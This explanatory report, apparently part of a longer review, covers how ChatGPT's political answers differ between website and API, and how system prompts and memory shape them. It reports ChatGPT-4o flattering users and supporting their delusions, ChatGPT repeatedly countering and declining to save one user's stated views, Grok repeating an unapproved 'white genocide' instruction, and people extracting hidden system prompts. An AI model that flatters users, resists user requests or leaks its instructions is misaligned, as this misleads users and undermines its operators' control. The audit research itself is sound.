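Welt and Bild are conservative titles owned by Axel Springer, a publisher that licenses its content to OpenAI. The licence may explain why they rank so high on the website, but the website also favoured popular outlets in general, including public broadcasters. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare Axel Springer's titles with equally popular ones that have no agreement with OpenAI. The API relied more on little-known sites and on encyclopedias such as Wikipedia, which made up almost 15% of its citations.

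The study did not find an overall conservative slant in the website's sources. The cited outlets' average political leaning was close to the national average, with most scores between 3.89 and 3.98 on a seven-point scale. An average can hide a large change in sources, because a conservative newspaper and a left-leaning one offset each other. Two users could read quite different accounts of the same coalition dispute even if their sources had the same average score.

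Asking for diverse sources also had a larger effect on the website, where it multiplied the number of different sites by 1.9, than through the API, where it multiplied the number by 1.4. An auditor who tested this request only through the API would therefore have underestimated its effect on what website users see. Some of the added sites were poor sources, including news-pravda.com, which has reported links to the Russian government.

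Web searches vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the difference between two routes would also appear between two attempts by the same route. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, measured both. They put 50 patients' health questions to GPT-5.4 three times on the ChatGPT website and three times through the API, with search switched on. To compare the sources, they used the Jaccard overlap:

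J = sites cited in both replies / all the different sites cited in either reply

The sites in two replies overlapped by about 39% on average when both replies came by the same route, and by 29.8% when one came from the website and the other from the API. Most of the mismatch between website and API replies was therefore ordinary variation from one reply to the next, and the change of route added about nine percentage points. If Pu and colleagues had asked each question only once by each route, they would have found that about 70% of the sites differed and might have attributed the whole difference to the interface.

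The gap also depends on the company. *Sources of Truth* (2026), which compared sources cited on mental health, found that the search service Perplexity and its API model cited almost the same mix of source types. For OpenAI, government and other public bodies provided 26.4% of ChatGPT's English citations but 70.6% of gpt-5.4-mini's, although ChatGPT may well have used another model for its answers.

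### Refusals and moderated replies

An audit that drops refusals can get different political scores through the API and consumer ChatGPT even if the model's positions are the same. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Gemini are more likely to decline to answer, soften their replies or leave out material on their websites than through their APIs. During one week in October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both ways.

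Twenty of the 100 prompts, including "How can I join the BLM movement?" and a question about Tiananmen Square, concerned political ideologies. The rest covered religion, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and subjects such as violence and drugs. For the website half of the test, the researchers pasted the prompts in by hand because the sites blocked their automation software.

GPT-4o, one of the two language models that judged the replies, found moderation in 18% of each chatbot's website replies, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's API replies and 9% of Gemini's. For the two chatbots combined, a separate classifier that the team had trained to recognise censored text labelled 82% of website replies and 58% of API replies as moderated.

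Both methods found more moderation on the websites, but their estimates of the amount differed greatly, partly because the tasks were different. The classifier read each reply on its own, while GPT-4o compared two replies and decided which was more moderated, or whether both or neither were moderated. Judges given the same task also reached different verdicts. On the ChatGPT pairs, GPT-4o matched the human annotators 47% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 matched them only 14% of the time, below the 25% expected from choosing among the four verdicts at random.

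GPT-4o's figures for ChatGPT are also weak evidence of a difference. GPT-4o only compared pairs of replies, so the percentages presumably count the pairs in which it rated one route's reply as more moderated than the other's. If so, the website was stricter for 18 statements and the API for 13, and 31 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly nearly half the time. The classifier's 24-point gap is too large to be chance, but it depends on a program that also labelled most of the API replies as moderated.

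The two halves of the test also differed in where the instruction appeared. Lipphardt and colleagues told the models, "You are an expert at responding to statements." Through the API they put this sentence in the system prompt, but on the websites they had to put it in the user's message, after whatever instructions the company had already supplied. The models may have given it different weight in the two positions.

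Pu and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction when they counted replies in which the model limited its own role with the words "I can't" or "I cannot". With GPT-5.4, 42.0% of the API replies contained one of these phrases, compared with 24.7% on the website. Most of these replies were not refusals, since a model can write "I can't diagnose this" and then give two pages of advice. But the automatic filter described in *Refusal Is Not Scored* removes every reply with such a phrase, so it would have discarded far more of the API replies than of the website replies.

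### Synchronized requests on nine benchmarks

The most careful paired audit includes no political questions. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) mainly asked whether API test results also hold for the chatbot that the public uses. They tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. Six covered general abilities such as mathematics and common sense, and the other three covered social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability.

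Their procedure would work equally well for a political audit. They used new accounts, switched off memory and chat history, and opened a new browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question. They disabled web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to search. Their software prepared the same question in every session, waited until all the sessions were ready, and then submitted it in all of them within seconds, so that an update would not affect one route before the other. They repeated every question five times.

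All seven systems were more accurate through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average, and more consistent. Wang and colleagues defined test-retest agreement as the probability that two attempts at the same question are both right or both wrong.

| System | API's lead in accuracy | Agreement through the API | Agreement on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 points | 96.5% | 90.9% |
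| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 points | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Average of all seven | 3.4 points | 96.9% | 94.8% |

The figures for agreement look similar until we turn them around. Two attempts with GPT 5.4 Thinking disagreed 3.5% of the time through the API and 9.1% of the time on the website, which is 2.6 times as often. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the link between agreement and random variation is

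A = p² + (1 − p)², so p(1 − p) = (1 − A) / 2

The variance of a single answer, p(1 − p), is proportional to the rate of disagreement, so an auditor using the website would need about 2.6 times as many runs as one using the API to get the same precision. If political answers behave similarly, the API audits have underestimated how much ChatGPT's answers vary for its users.

One benchmark, WinoGrande, has a large influence on this result. On this test of common sense, in which the model works out what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking was 19.0 points less accurate on the website and its agreement was 18.4 points lower. If the nine benchmarks count equally, WinoGrande contributes about 2.1 points of the 4.6-point gap in accuracy and 2.0 of the 5.6-point gap in agreement. The difference between routes on a typical question would then be smaller than the average gaps.

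Switching between the API and the website could also change which of two models scored higher. On the social-bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). If the same can happen with political tests, an API comparison might show that a new version is closer to the centre while the website version has moved away from it. The repeated PCT tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 used the API, so they can't rule this out.

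Accuracy has no direct equivalent in a political test, because a statement about taxes has no correct answer. We also can't infer from the 3.4-point difference how many answers would change. If the website gets ten questions wrong that the API gets right, and the API gets eight wrong that the website gets right, the scores differ by two questions although 18 answers differ. In a political test, those 18 changes could mostly cancel out or all move the result to the left.

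Wang and colleagues also tried to recreate the websites through the API. For the five models whose system prompts people have published online, they added the published text before each question. Agreement between attempts fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' 94.8%. But the average accuracy gap between the API and the websites, counting differences in either direction, only narrowed from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

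The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so this result doesn't prove that OpenAI's real instructions have no effect on accuracy. It is a problem mainly for auditors who want to use the API with a leaked prompt as a substitute for ChatGPT. Changing the sampling settings didn't close the gap either, and changing the amount of reasoning made a modest difference for only one model on one benchmark.

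### Gaps that reverse between versions

Several studies suggest that the website doesn't always differ from the API in the same way, so auditors can't measure the difference once and correct for it. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's replies were longer, easier to read and more heavily formatted on the website than through the API. GPT-5.4's website replies were also slightly longer, but harder to read and less heavily formatted. GPT-5.3 asked users for further information more often on the website, while GPT-5.4 did so more often through the API.

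The medical content changed much less than the style. Two GPT-5.3 replies shared about 65% of the medical concepts they added to the question when they came by the same route, and about 62% when they came by different routes. A political audit might likewise find the same arguments in a different tone. That would hardly affect a count of left-leaning arguments, but it could affect readers' impressions of slant.

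Longer conversations have produced bigger differences. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 scenarios, with conversation starters on topics such as vaccines, UFOs and delusions of grandeur. Each scenario ran for 20 exchanges with ChatGPT-4o and again with ChatGPT-5, on the website and through the API, making 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages into the website by hand and graded every reply.

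Through the API, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, as it did on the website. It recommended outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the difference in harmful behaviour was smaller and reversed, with more on the website. The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations and agreement between the graders was moderate, but the reversal also appeared when GPT-5 did the grading.

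OpenAI describes the two API models in this experiment as versions for evaluating what people get at chatgpt.com, so they should have matched the website unusually well. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated a test with the same API model name two months later and got the opposite behaviour. An auditor who had calibrated the API against the website at the time of the first test would have applied the wrong correction by the second.

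The same uncertainty applies to the finding that GPT-5's answers shift to the right when a user claims to be conservative, because researchers measured that shift through the API. If the website makes a model more or less sycophantic, the same claim could shift its answers by a different amount there, even if an anonymous user would get the same answers through both.

A recent study of psychological questionnaires also used both APIs and consumer accounts, but it doesn't isolate the difference between them. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models through APIs. In a separate experiment, 15 volunteers filled in the same questionnaires, then had their usual chatbots do so through their own accounts. The volunteers used different chatbots, including several versions of GPT, and the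 accounts had memory functions. The researchers compared each account's results with its owner's and found correlations between 0.44 and 0.88 across 40 psychological scales.

These correlations might mean that the chatbots had adapted to their users, but a chatbot that described an average person would also correlate with nearly every volunteer. This is because most healthy adults score low on scales for severe symptoms and higher on scales for ordinary traits. To detect adaptation, researchers would need to check whether the answers from each account resemble its owner's more than they resemble those of the other 14 people. Political questionnaires have the same problem, since a left-leaning chatbot will match a left-leaning user even if it has no information about them.

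### Designing a paired Political Compass Test

None of these paired studies gave the PCT to consumer ChatGPT and to the matching API model. Such a test would be fairly easy to design by combining the procedures of Wang and colleagues with the repeated prompts of the better API audits. It would need more than two conditions, because the website differs from the API in several ways at once:

| Condition | System prompt | Memory and custom instructions | Web search |
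|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API | None | None | Off |
| API with a circulated ChatGPT prompt | The circulated text | None | Off |
| Website with personal features off | OpenAI's | Off | Off |
| Website as people use it | OpenAI's | On | On |

Comparing the two API conditions would show the effect of the circulated text. If the website with personal features off still gave different answers, the cause would have to be something the auditor couldn't copy, such as the real instructions, a filter or a different model. The last condition needs real users' accounts, because a new account has nothing in its memory. The Algorithms+Elections Project met this need by having participants ask the questions themselves.

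The hardest part of the comparison is matching the models. ChatGPT's menu may show a name like "GPT 5.3 Instant", but OpenAI doesn't reveal the exact version behind each reply. Wang and colleagues matched GPT 5.3 Instant with gpt-5.3-chat-latest, an API name without a date, and GPT 5.4 Thinking with a dated snapshot. They acknowledge that some of the gaps they found between the API and ChatGPT may come from differences between models. Auditors should at least select one model in the menu, so that the automatic router doesn't choose a different one for each question.

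Testing several API versions would also help. If the PCT scores of all plausible API versions are within half a point of each other, but the website's score is two points from each of them, a version mismatch is less likely to be the explanation. It remains possible, since OpenAI could run a version on the website that it doesn't offer to developers.

Each statement should go into a new chat, in several wordings, and the test should include both forced choices and open answers. For each statement, the effect of the route can then be separated from random variation by a simple calculation. Let A(web) be the probability that two website replies fall into the same category (agreement, disagreement or no position), A(API) the same probability for two API replies, and A(cross) the probability for one reply from each. The effect of the route is

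R = ½ · [A(web) + A(API)] − A(cross)

If the two routes give each kind of reply equally often, R is zero, however erratic the replies are. If each route always gives the same reply and the two replies differ, R is 1. Here is an invented statement:

| Reply | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 80% | 30% |
| Disagrees | 10% | 10% |
| Takes no position | 10% | 60% |

Two API replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. Two website replies match with probability 0.46, and an API reply matches a website reply with probability 0.31. The average of the first two is 0.56, so R is 0.56 − 0.31 = 0.25, a substantial effect. If the auditor dropped the replies without a position, agreement would make up 89% of the API answers and 75% of the website answers, and the PCT would show only a modest change. Most of the difference is in how often the model takes a side, as it was with Convovo's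 voting question.

R does not indicate political direction, so the auditor would also need to calculate the two PCT coordinates for each wording and subtract one from the other. The same paired design could also show whether the route explains why OpenAI could not replicate the *Washington Post*'s results for GPT-5.5.

The work would take days. With 62 statements, five wordings and ten repetitions, each condition requires 3,100 replies. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies' servers, and at that rate one website condition would take 62 hours. Copying the replies by hand, at one a minute, would take about 52 hours.

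Legal and technical limits are a bigger obstacle. Wang and colleagues have published their software for sending questions through the websites, but they warn that the platforms' terms of service may restrict automated browsing, even for research. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate the process but failed for technical reasons. Researchers can copy the text manually instead, but this makes it laborious to repeat the test whenever OpenAI changes the model.

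Pu and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to give researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product, including its hidden instructions and features. Their proposal is for health chatbots, but it would solve the same problem for political audits. An auditor could then run the PCT thousands of times on the version of ChatGPT that people use, and switch off one feature at a time to see which ones change the score.

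## What system prompts and personal settings do to political answers

Researchers can change one setting at a time instead of comparing the whole ChatGPT website with the API. They can write their own system prompt through an API, or fill in custom instructions or turn on memory on the website. System prompts and personal settings can both change political answers. The best evidence on real system prompts comes from xAI's Grok, because xAI publishes Grok's prompts and OpenAI keeps most of ChatGPT's hidden.

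### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI publishes the behaviour it is aiming for in its *Model Spec* (2025). The 27 October version ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. The default of taking an objective point of view ranks at the user level, so a user or developer can change it, but only explicitly.

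On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance. It should still state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. On disputed subjects, it should give the strongest arguments for each position and weight its attention by how widely people accept the position and how well evidence supports it. Because objectivity in this sense doesn't require equal space, an auditor who counts sentences for each side could find a slant in an answer that OpenAI considers correct.

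One example in the document is "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The approved answer has a paragraph on revenue and fairness, then one on investment and capital flight, and takes no side. In the *Washington Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 favoured raising these taxes when a system prompt limited it to 30 words. Either the model falls short of OpenAI's standard on this question, or the word limit caused it to take a side.

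In another example, directly relevant to forced-choice audits, a user insists that the model must pick a side or the user will be punished, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin. A model that answered the Political Compass Test (PCT) this way would score near the centre on average. GPT-5 scored clearly left when Törnberg and Schimmel tested it in April 2026, so it was not choosing at random.

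OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's promise never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. The promise doesn't cover unintended effects. An instruction to keep answers short, for example, could make them more one-sided. Outsiders can't see the system prompt, so they can't check whether OpenAI keeps the promise.

The Model Spec also describes target behaviour, which is usually up to three months ahead of what OpenAI's models actually do. OpenAI estimates that GPT-4o complied with the spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These rates cover every kind of behaviour, from tone to safety, so they don't measure how often political answers comply.

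### What circulates as ChatGPT's system prompt

People have tried to get chatbots to repeat their hidden instructions and posted the results online. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence because the model may leave parts out or make up plausible ones, and some prompts forbid disclosure. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, suggests that its customers tell the model to decline such requests because the rules are "confidential and permanent".

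Even an accurate copy of a system prompt can go out of date the day after someone posts it. For reasons like this, Wang and colleagues treat their experiment with circulated prompts as a rough check on one layer of the instructions companies give their models, not a reconstruction of all of them.

Under the Model Spec, only OpenAI can write system-level messages, and these outrank a developer's instructions. If a researcher pastes the circulated text into an API call as a developer's instruction, the model may therefore give it less weight than it gives the original on the website. OpenAI also reserves the right to insert system messages into API calls, and developers may not know about them. Even if an auditor adds no instructions to a call, it may still contain some from OpenAI.

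### The same identity in two positions

The position of information can matter as well as its content. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six models a fact about the user in either the system prompt or the user's message. They tested one large and one small model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using APIs at temperature zero.

The researchers used 50 identities, nine of them political, including liberal, conservative, socialist and nationalist. They introduced each identity to the model as its audience and then asked for 200 words on each of the 50 groups. A separate program scored how negative each description was. If s(i, j) is the negativity of the description of group j written for audience i, the bias for that group is

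B(j) = max s(i, j) − min s(i, j)

where the maximum and minimum are taken over all the audiences. Suppose the model describes centrists with a negativity of 0.1 to most audiences but 0.8 to socialists. The bias for centrists is then 0.7. The researchers averaged B over the 50 described groups and subtracted the result for user messages from the result for system prompts.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
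|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o-mini) | +0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Google | +0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | +0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | +0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | +0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

A positive number means that descriptions varied more between audiences when the identity was in the system prompt. This was true of every model except GPT-4o-mini, for which the identity's position made practically no difference.

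The political examples come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model described centrists as people who help to maintain an unequal status quo. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model described centrists as lacking "the courage and conviction" to defend the nation's values. When the same users introduced themselves in their own messages, both got a bland description of centrists as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

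But the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. In one, the system prompt read "You are talking to" a person with the given identity, followed by an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". In the other, the user's message contained only "I am" and the identity, and the system prompt called the model a helpful assistant. A model that writes like a socialist in the first condition may be following the added instruction. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers would have had to move the whole text, including the instruction, from the system prompt to the user's message.

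Neumann and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes wrongly presented the user's identity as their own, beginning replies with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". This happened especially in the smaller Google and Anthropic models, which suggests that they treated the instruction as a request to play a role.

The measure also depends on extremes, so one hostile description among 50 audiences can produce the same B as a steady spread of opinion. The averages cover health, religion, sexuality and other identities as well as politics, so GPT-4o's +0.127 is not an estimate of a political effect.

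In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios such as organ transplants and disaster relief. In every model but Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message. When the researchers only hinted at the identity through habits and values, the user's message had more influence than the system prompt in the larger models.

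The experiments show that a line about the user in a system prompt can change how a model describes political groups. ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions can supply such facts without the user mentioning them in the chat, so its answers could shift in the same way. The size of the effect would depend on the text OpenAI puts around those facts, which outsiders can't see.

### Grok under its own published prompts

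In 2025, xAI repeatedly rewrote Grok's system prompt after its owner, Elon Musk, and others complained that the chatbot was too progressive. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in early July that the latest version of the prompt told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Because xAI publishes these prompts, *The New York Times* could reconstruct earlier versions of the chatbot and put questions to them.

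According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, New York Times reporters tested Grok on 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They submitted the questions through the API under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

| System prompt | Relevant instruction | Example or overall result |
|---|---|---|
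| 16 May 2025 | Before the July changes | Declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Give "politically incorrect" answers | Answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents |
| 11 July | Be more independent and don't blindly trust mainstream media | More than half of the answers had moved to the right |
| None of the consumer prompts | Business version of Grok | Much more neutral, similar to ChatGPT or Gemini |

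The shift was strongest on government and the economy. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination, while Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that its answers on those topics moved further left. If Heise is right, a single left-right average would understate the effect of the prompts, because the opposite shifts would partly cancel out.

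Some answers did not follow the pattern. Under the prompt of 8 July, Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and three days later that there were two. Random variation could explain one such change, but it is less likely to explain a shift on more than half of the questions.

This is the most direct evidence that a company can change a chatbot's politics with a few sentences. If the reporters kept the underlying model the same, only the prompt could have caused the systematic differences. The business version's neutral answers support the same conclusion. They also suggest why American readers judged Grok the most left-leaning major model in late summer 2025. The researchers in that study used their own system prompt, so they probably tested Grok without xAI's instructions.

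The social answers show that an instruction can push against what a model learned in training without replacing it. Instructions can also have unwanted effects. In May, an employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt without approval, and Grok repeated it in public until xAI disabled it. In early July, Grok praised Hitler while instructed to be politically incorrect, and xAI temporarily withdrew the instruction.

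The Grok test shows that a system prompt could change ChatGPT's political answers, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's prompt does. xAI wrote its instructions to change Grok's answers, whereas OpenAI has promised not to use system messages this way. The effect may also be larger or smaller in ChatGPT, since models can respond differently to the same instructions. Still, the test means that an API audit without the consumer prompt could get a chatbot's political direction wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out for ChatGPT by reading its prompt.

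Auditors may still be able to detect a change in a hidden prompt from the answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method for detecting ideological steering and tests it on Grok 4's real system prompt and a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest the method works on a long commercial prompt as well as on short artificial ones. The test used only one rewrite, made by hand with an obvious slant, so the method might miss a subtler change. Auditors would also need answers from before the change.

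### Four opinions in a ChatGPT profile

Custom instructions and memory are the parts of ChatGPT's input that users can change. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether a few political opinions stored there affected answers to other questions. They used GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website with three new accounts.

The two invented user profiles, one Republican and one Democratic, each contained four opinions. The Republican put gun rights before gun control, wanted abortion to be illegal, opposed diversity programmes and was concerned about vaccination. The Democrat held the opposite views. Neither profile mentioned a party or a country.

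The researchers switched memory off in one account. They used it without a profile, then with each set of opinions entered in the box for anything else ChatGPT should know about the user. The other two accounts stored the opinions as memories. In all five conditions, the researchers asked the same eight questions, each in a new chat, on subjects such as recent news, the world's biggest problems, climate change and immigration.

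Some answers changed a lot. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing border barriers, introducing term limits for Congress and supporting school choice to the Republican with custom instructions. To the Democrat, it suggested reforming elections and investing in clean energy. When asked how to improve the world, it suggested church programmes and secure borders to the same Republican. The profile contained nothing about immigration or religion, so ChatGPT had apparently inferred a wider set of views from the four opinions in it.

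Other answers hardly changed. Those on climate change were similar in every condition, those on voter registration all supported it, and the choice of news stories had no clear connection with the profile.

To compare the wording, the researchers calculated the Jaccard overlap between answers, counting different words instead of cited sites. The averages over the eight questions were:

| Answers compared | Average overlap |
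|---|---|
| No profile and Democratic custom instructions | 0.32 |
| No profile and Democratic memories | 0.31 |
| No profile and Republican custom instructions | 0.26 |
| No profile and Republican memories | 0.25 |
| The two Democratic versions | 0.30 |
| The two Republican versions | 0.23 |

Answers without a profile were closest to those for the Democrat, which Karadal and Keküllüoğlu take as support for the finding that ChatGPT leans left by default. The table gives only modest support, because the two Republican versions had the lowest word overlap of any pair, and they should have resembled each other if word overlap measured politics well.

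Layout may explain part of this. The Republican account with memories often got short paragraphs where other accounts got bullet points under headings such as "Why it Matters". The researchers suspect that OpenAI was introducing a new style to accounts at different times. Shared headings alone would raise the overlap between two answers.

The answers with no profile and with each of the two sets of custom instructions all came from the same account, so comparing them avoids differences between accounts. The Democratic answers were closer to the no-profile answers on five questions, and the Republican answers were closer on three. The gap was largest, at 0.13 to 0.15, on the three broad questions about problems and improvements. One would expect this pattern from a left-leaning default, because those questions leave ChatGPT the most freedom to choose its subject.

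The study has only about 50 answers. The researchers asked the two questions about recent events twice and the other six only once per condition, so they can't tell how much two answers to the same question would have differed without a profile. The news answers varied enough from one day to the next for this to matter. Asking each question 20 times in every condition would have shown whether 0.32 and 0.26 are really different.

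The researchers found it harder than expected to get the opinions into ChatGPT's memory, especially the Republican's. ChatGPT saved nothing when they repeated the bare statements up to ten times, so they began discussing the statements with it. It then saved the Democrat's view on abortion after eight prompts and the views on guns and diversity programmes at the first attempt. For the Republican, it responded to 20 prompts against diversity programmes and 10 about vaccination with counterarguments and did not save the views. It saved them only when told directly to remember them.

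That difference could itself be political, but one account per side can't establish this. The conversations were not identical, and the order may have mattered, because ChatGPT readily saved the Republican's support for gun rights once it had saved an opinion on abortion. The amount of stored text also differed between the memory conditions. The custom instructions are the better test because they differed only in the opinions.

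The results seem to conflict with OpenAI's 2026 statement that only an explicit instruction should override objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who writes "I oppose DEI programs" describes a view without asking ChatGPT to slant its answers. A user who wants relevant suggestions may welcome a mention of border security, but the Model Spec of October 2025 rules out letting personalisation override the objectivity default. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4o was the least compliant of those OpenAI tested, but GPT-5's strong response to a declared conservative in the asker-cue experiments is a reason not to assume this.

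### Disclosure under US procurement rules

The US government lets AI companies disclose their system prompts as one way to show that their products are neutral. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, not the answers the public gets on the ChatGPT website.

The order requires such models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. It also directed the White House budget office to let companies meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and to avoid demanding the model's weights where feasible.

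The budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. Agencies must obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users and a way to report bad output. This minimum does not include the system prompt, although agencies that want closer scrutiny can ask for more information. OpenAI could therefore presumably rely on documents such as the Model Spec and its own bias evaluation while keeping ChatGPT's prompt private.

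A published system prompt would be weak evidence of neutrality. Most API audits found a left lean in OpenAI's models without any consumer system prompt, so a model could lean even with a neutral prompt. Readers also can't always recognise a slanted instruction. One Grok prompt included an instruction not to trust the mainstream media blindly. The instruction names no party and might pass for good advice, but Grok's answers moved to the right under that prompt.

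Disclosure of system prompts is more useful for testing. An auditor who has the exact prompt and the model it is used with can ask the same questions with and without the prompt, as *The New York Times* did with Grok, and measure how the answers change. For ChatGPT, the auditor would also need to know how OpenAI presents custom instructions and memories to the model, because an auditor can't tell from a neutral system prompt how ChatGPT uses a person's opinions.
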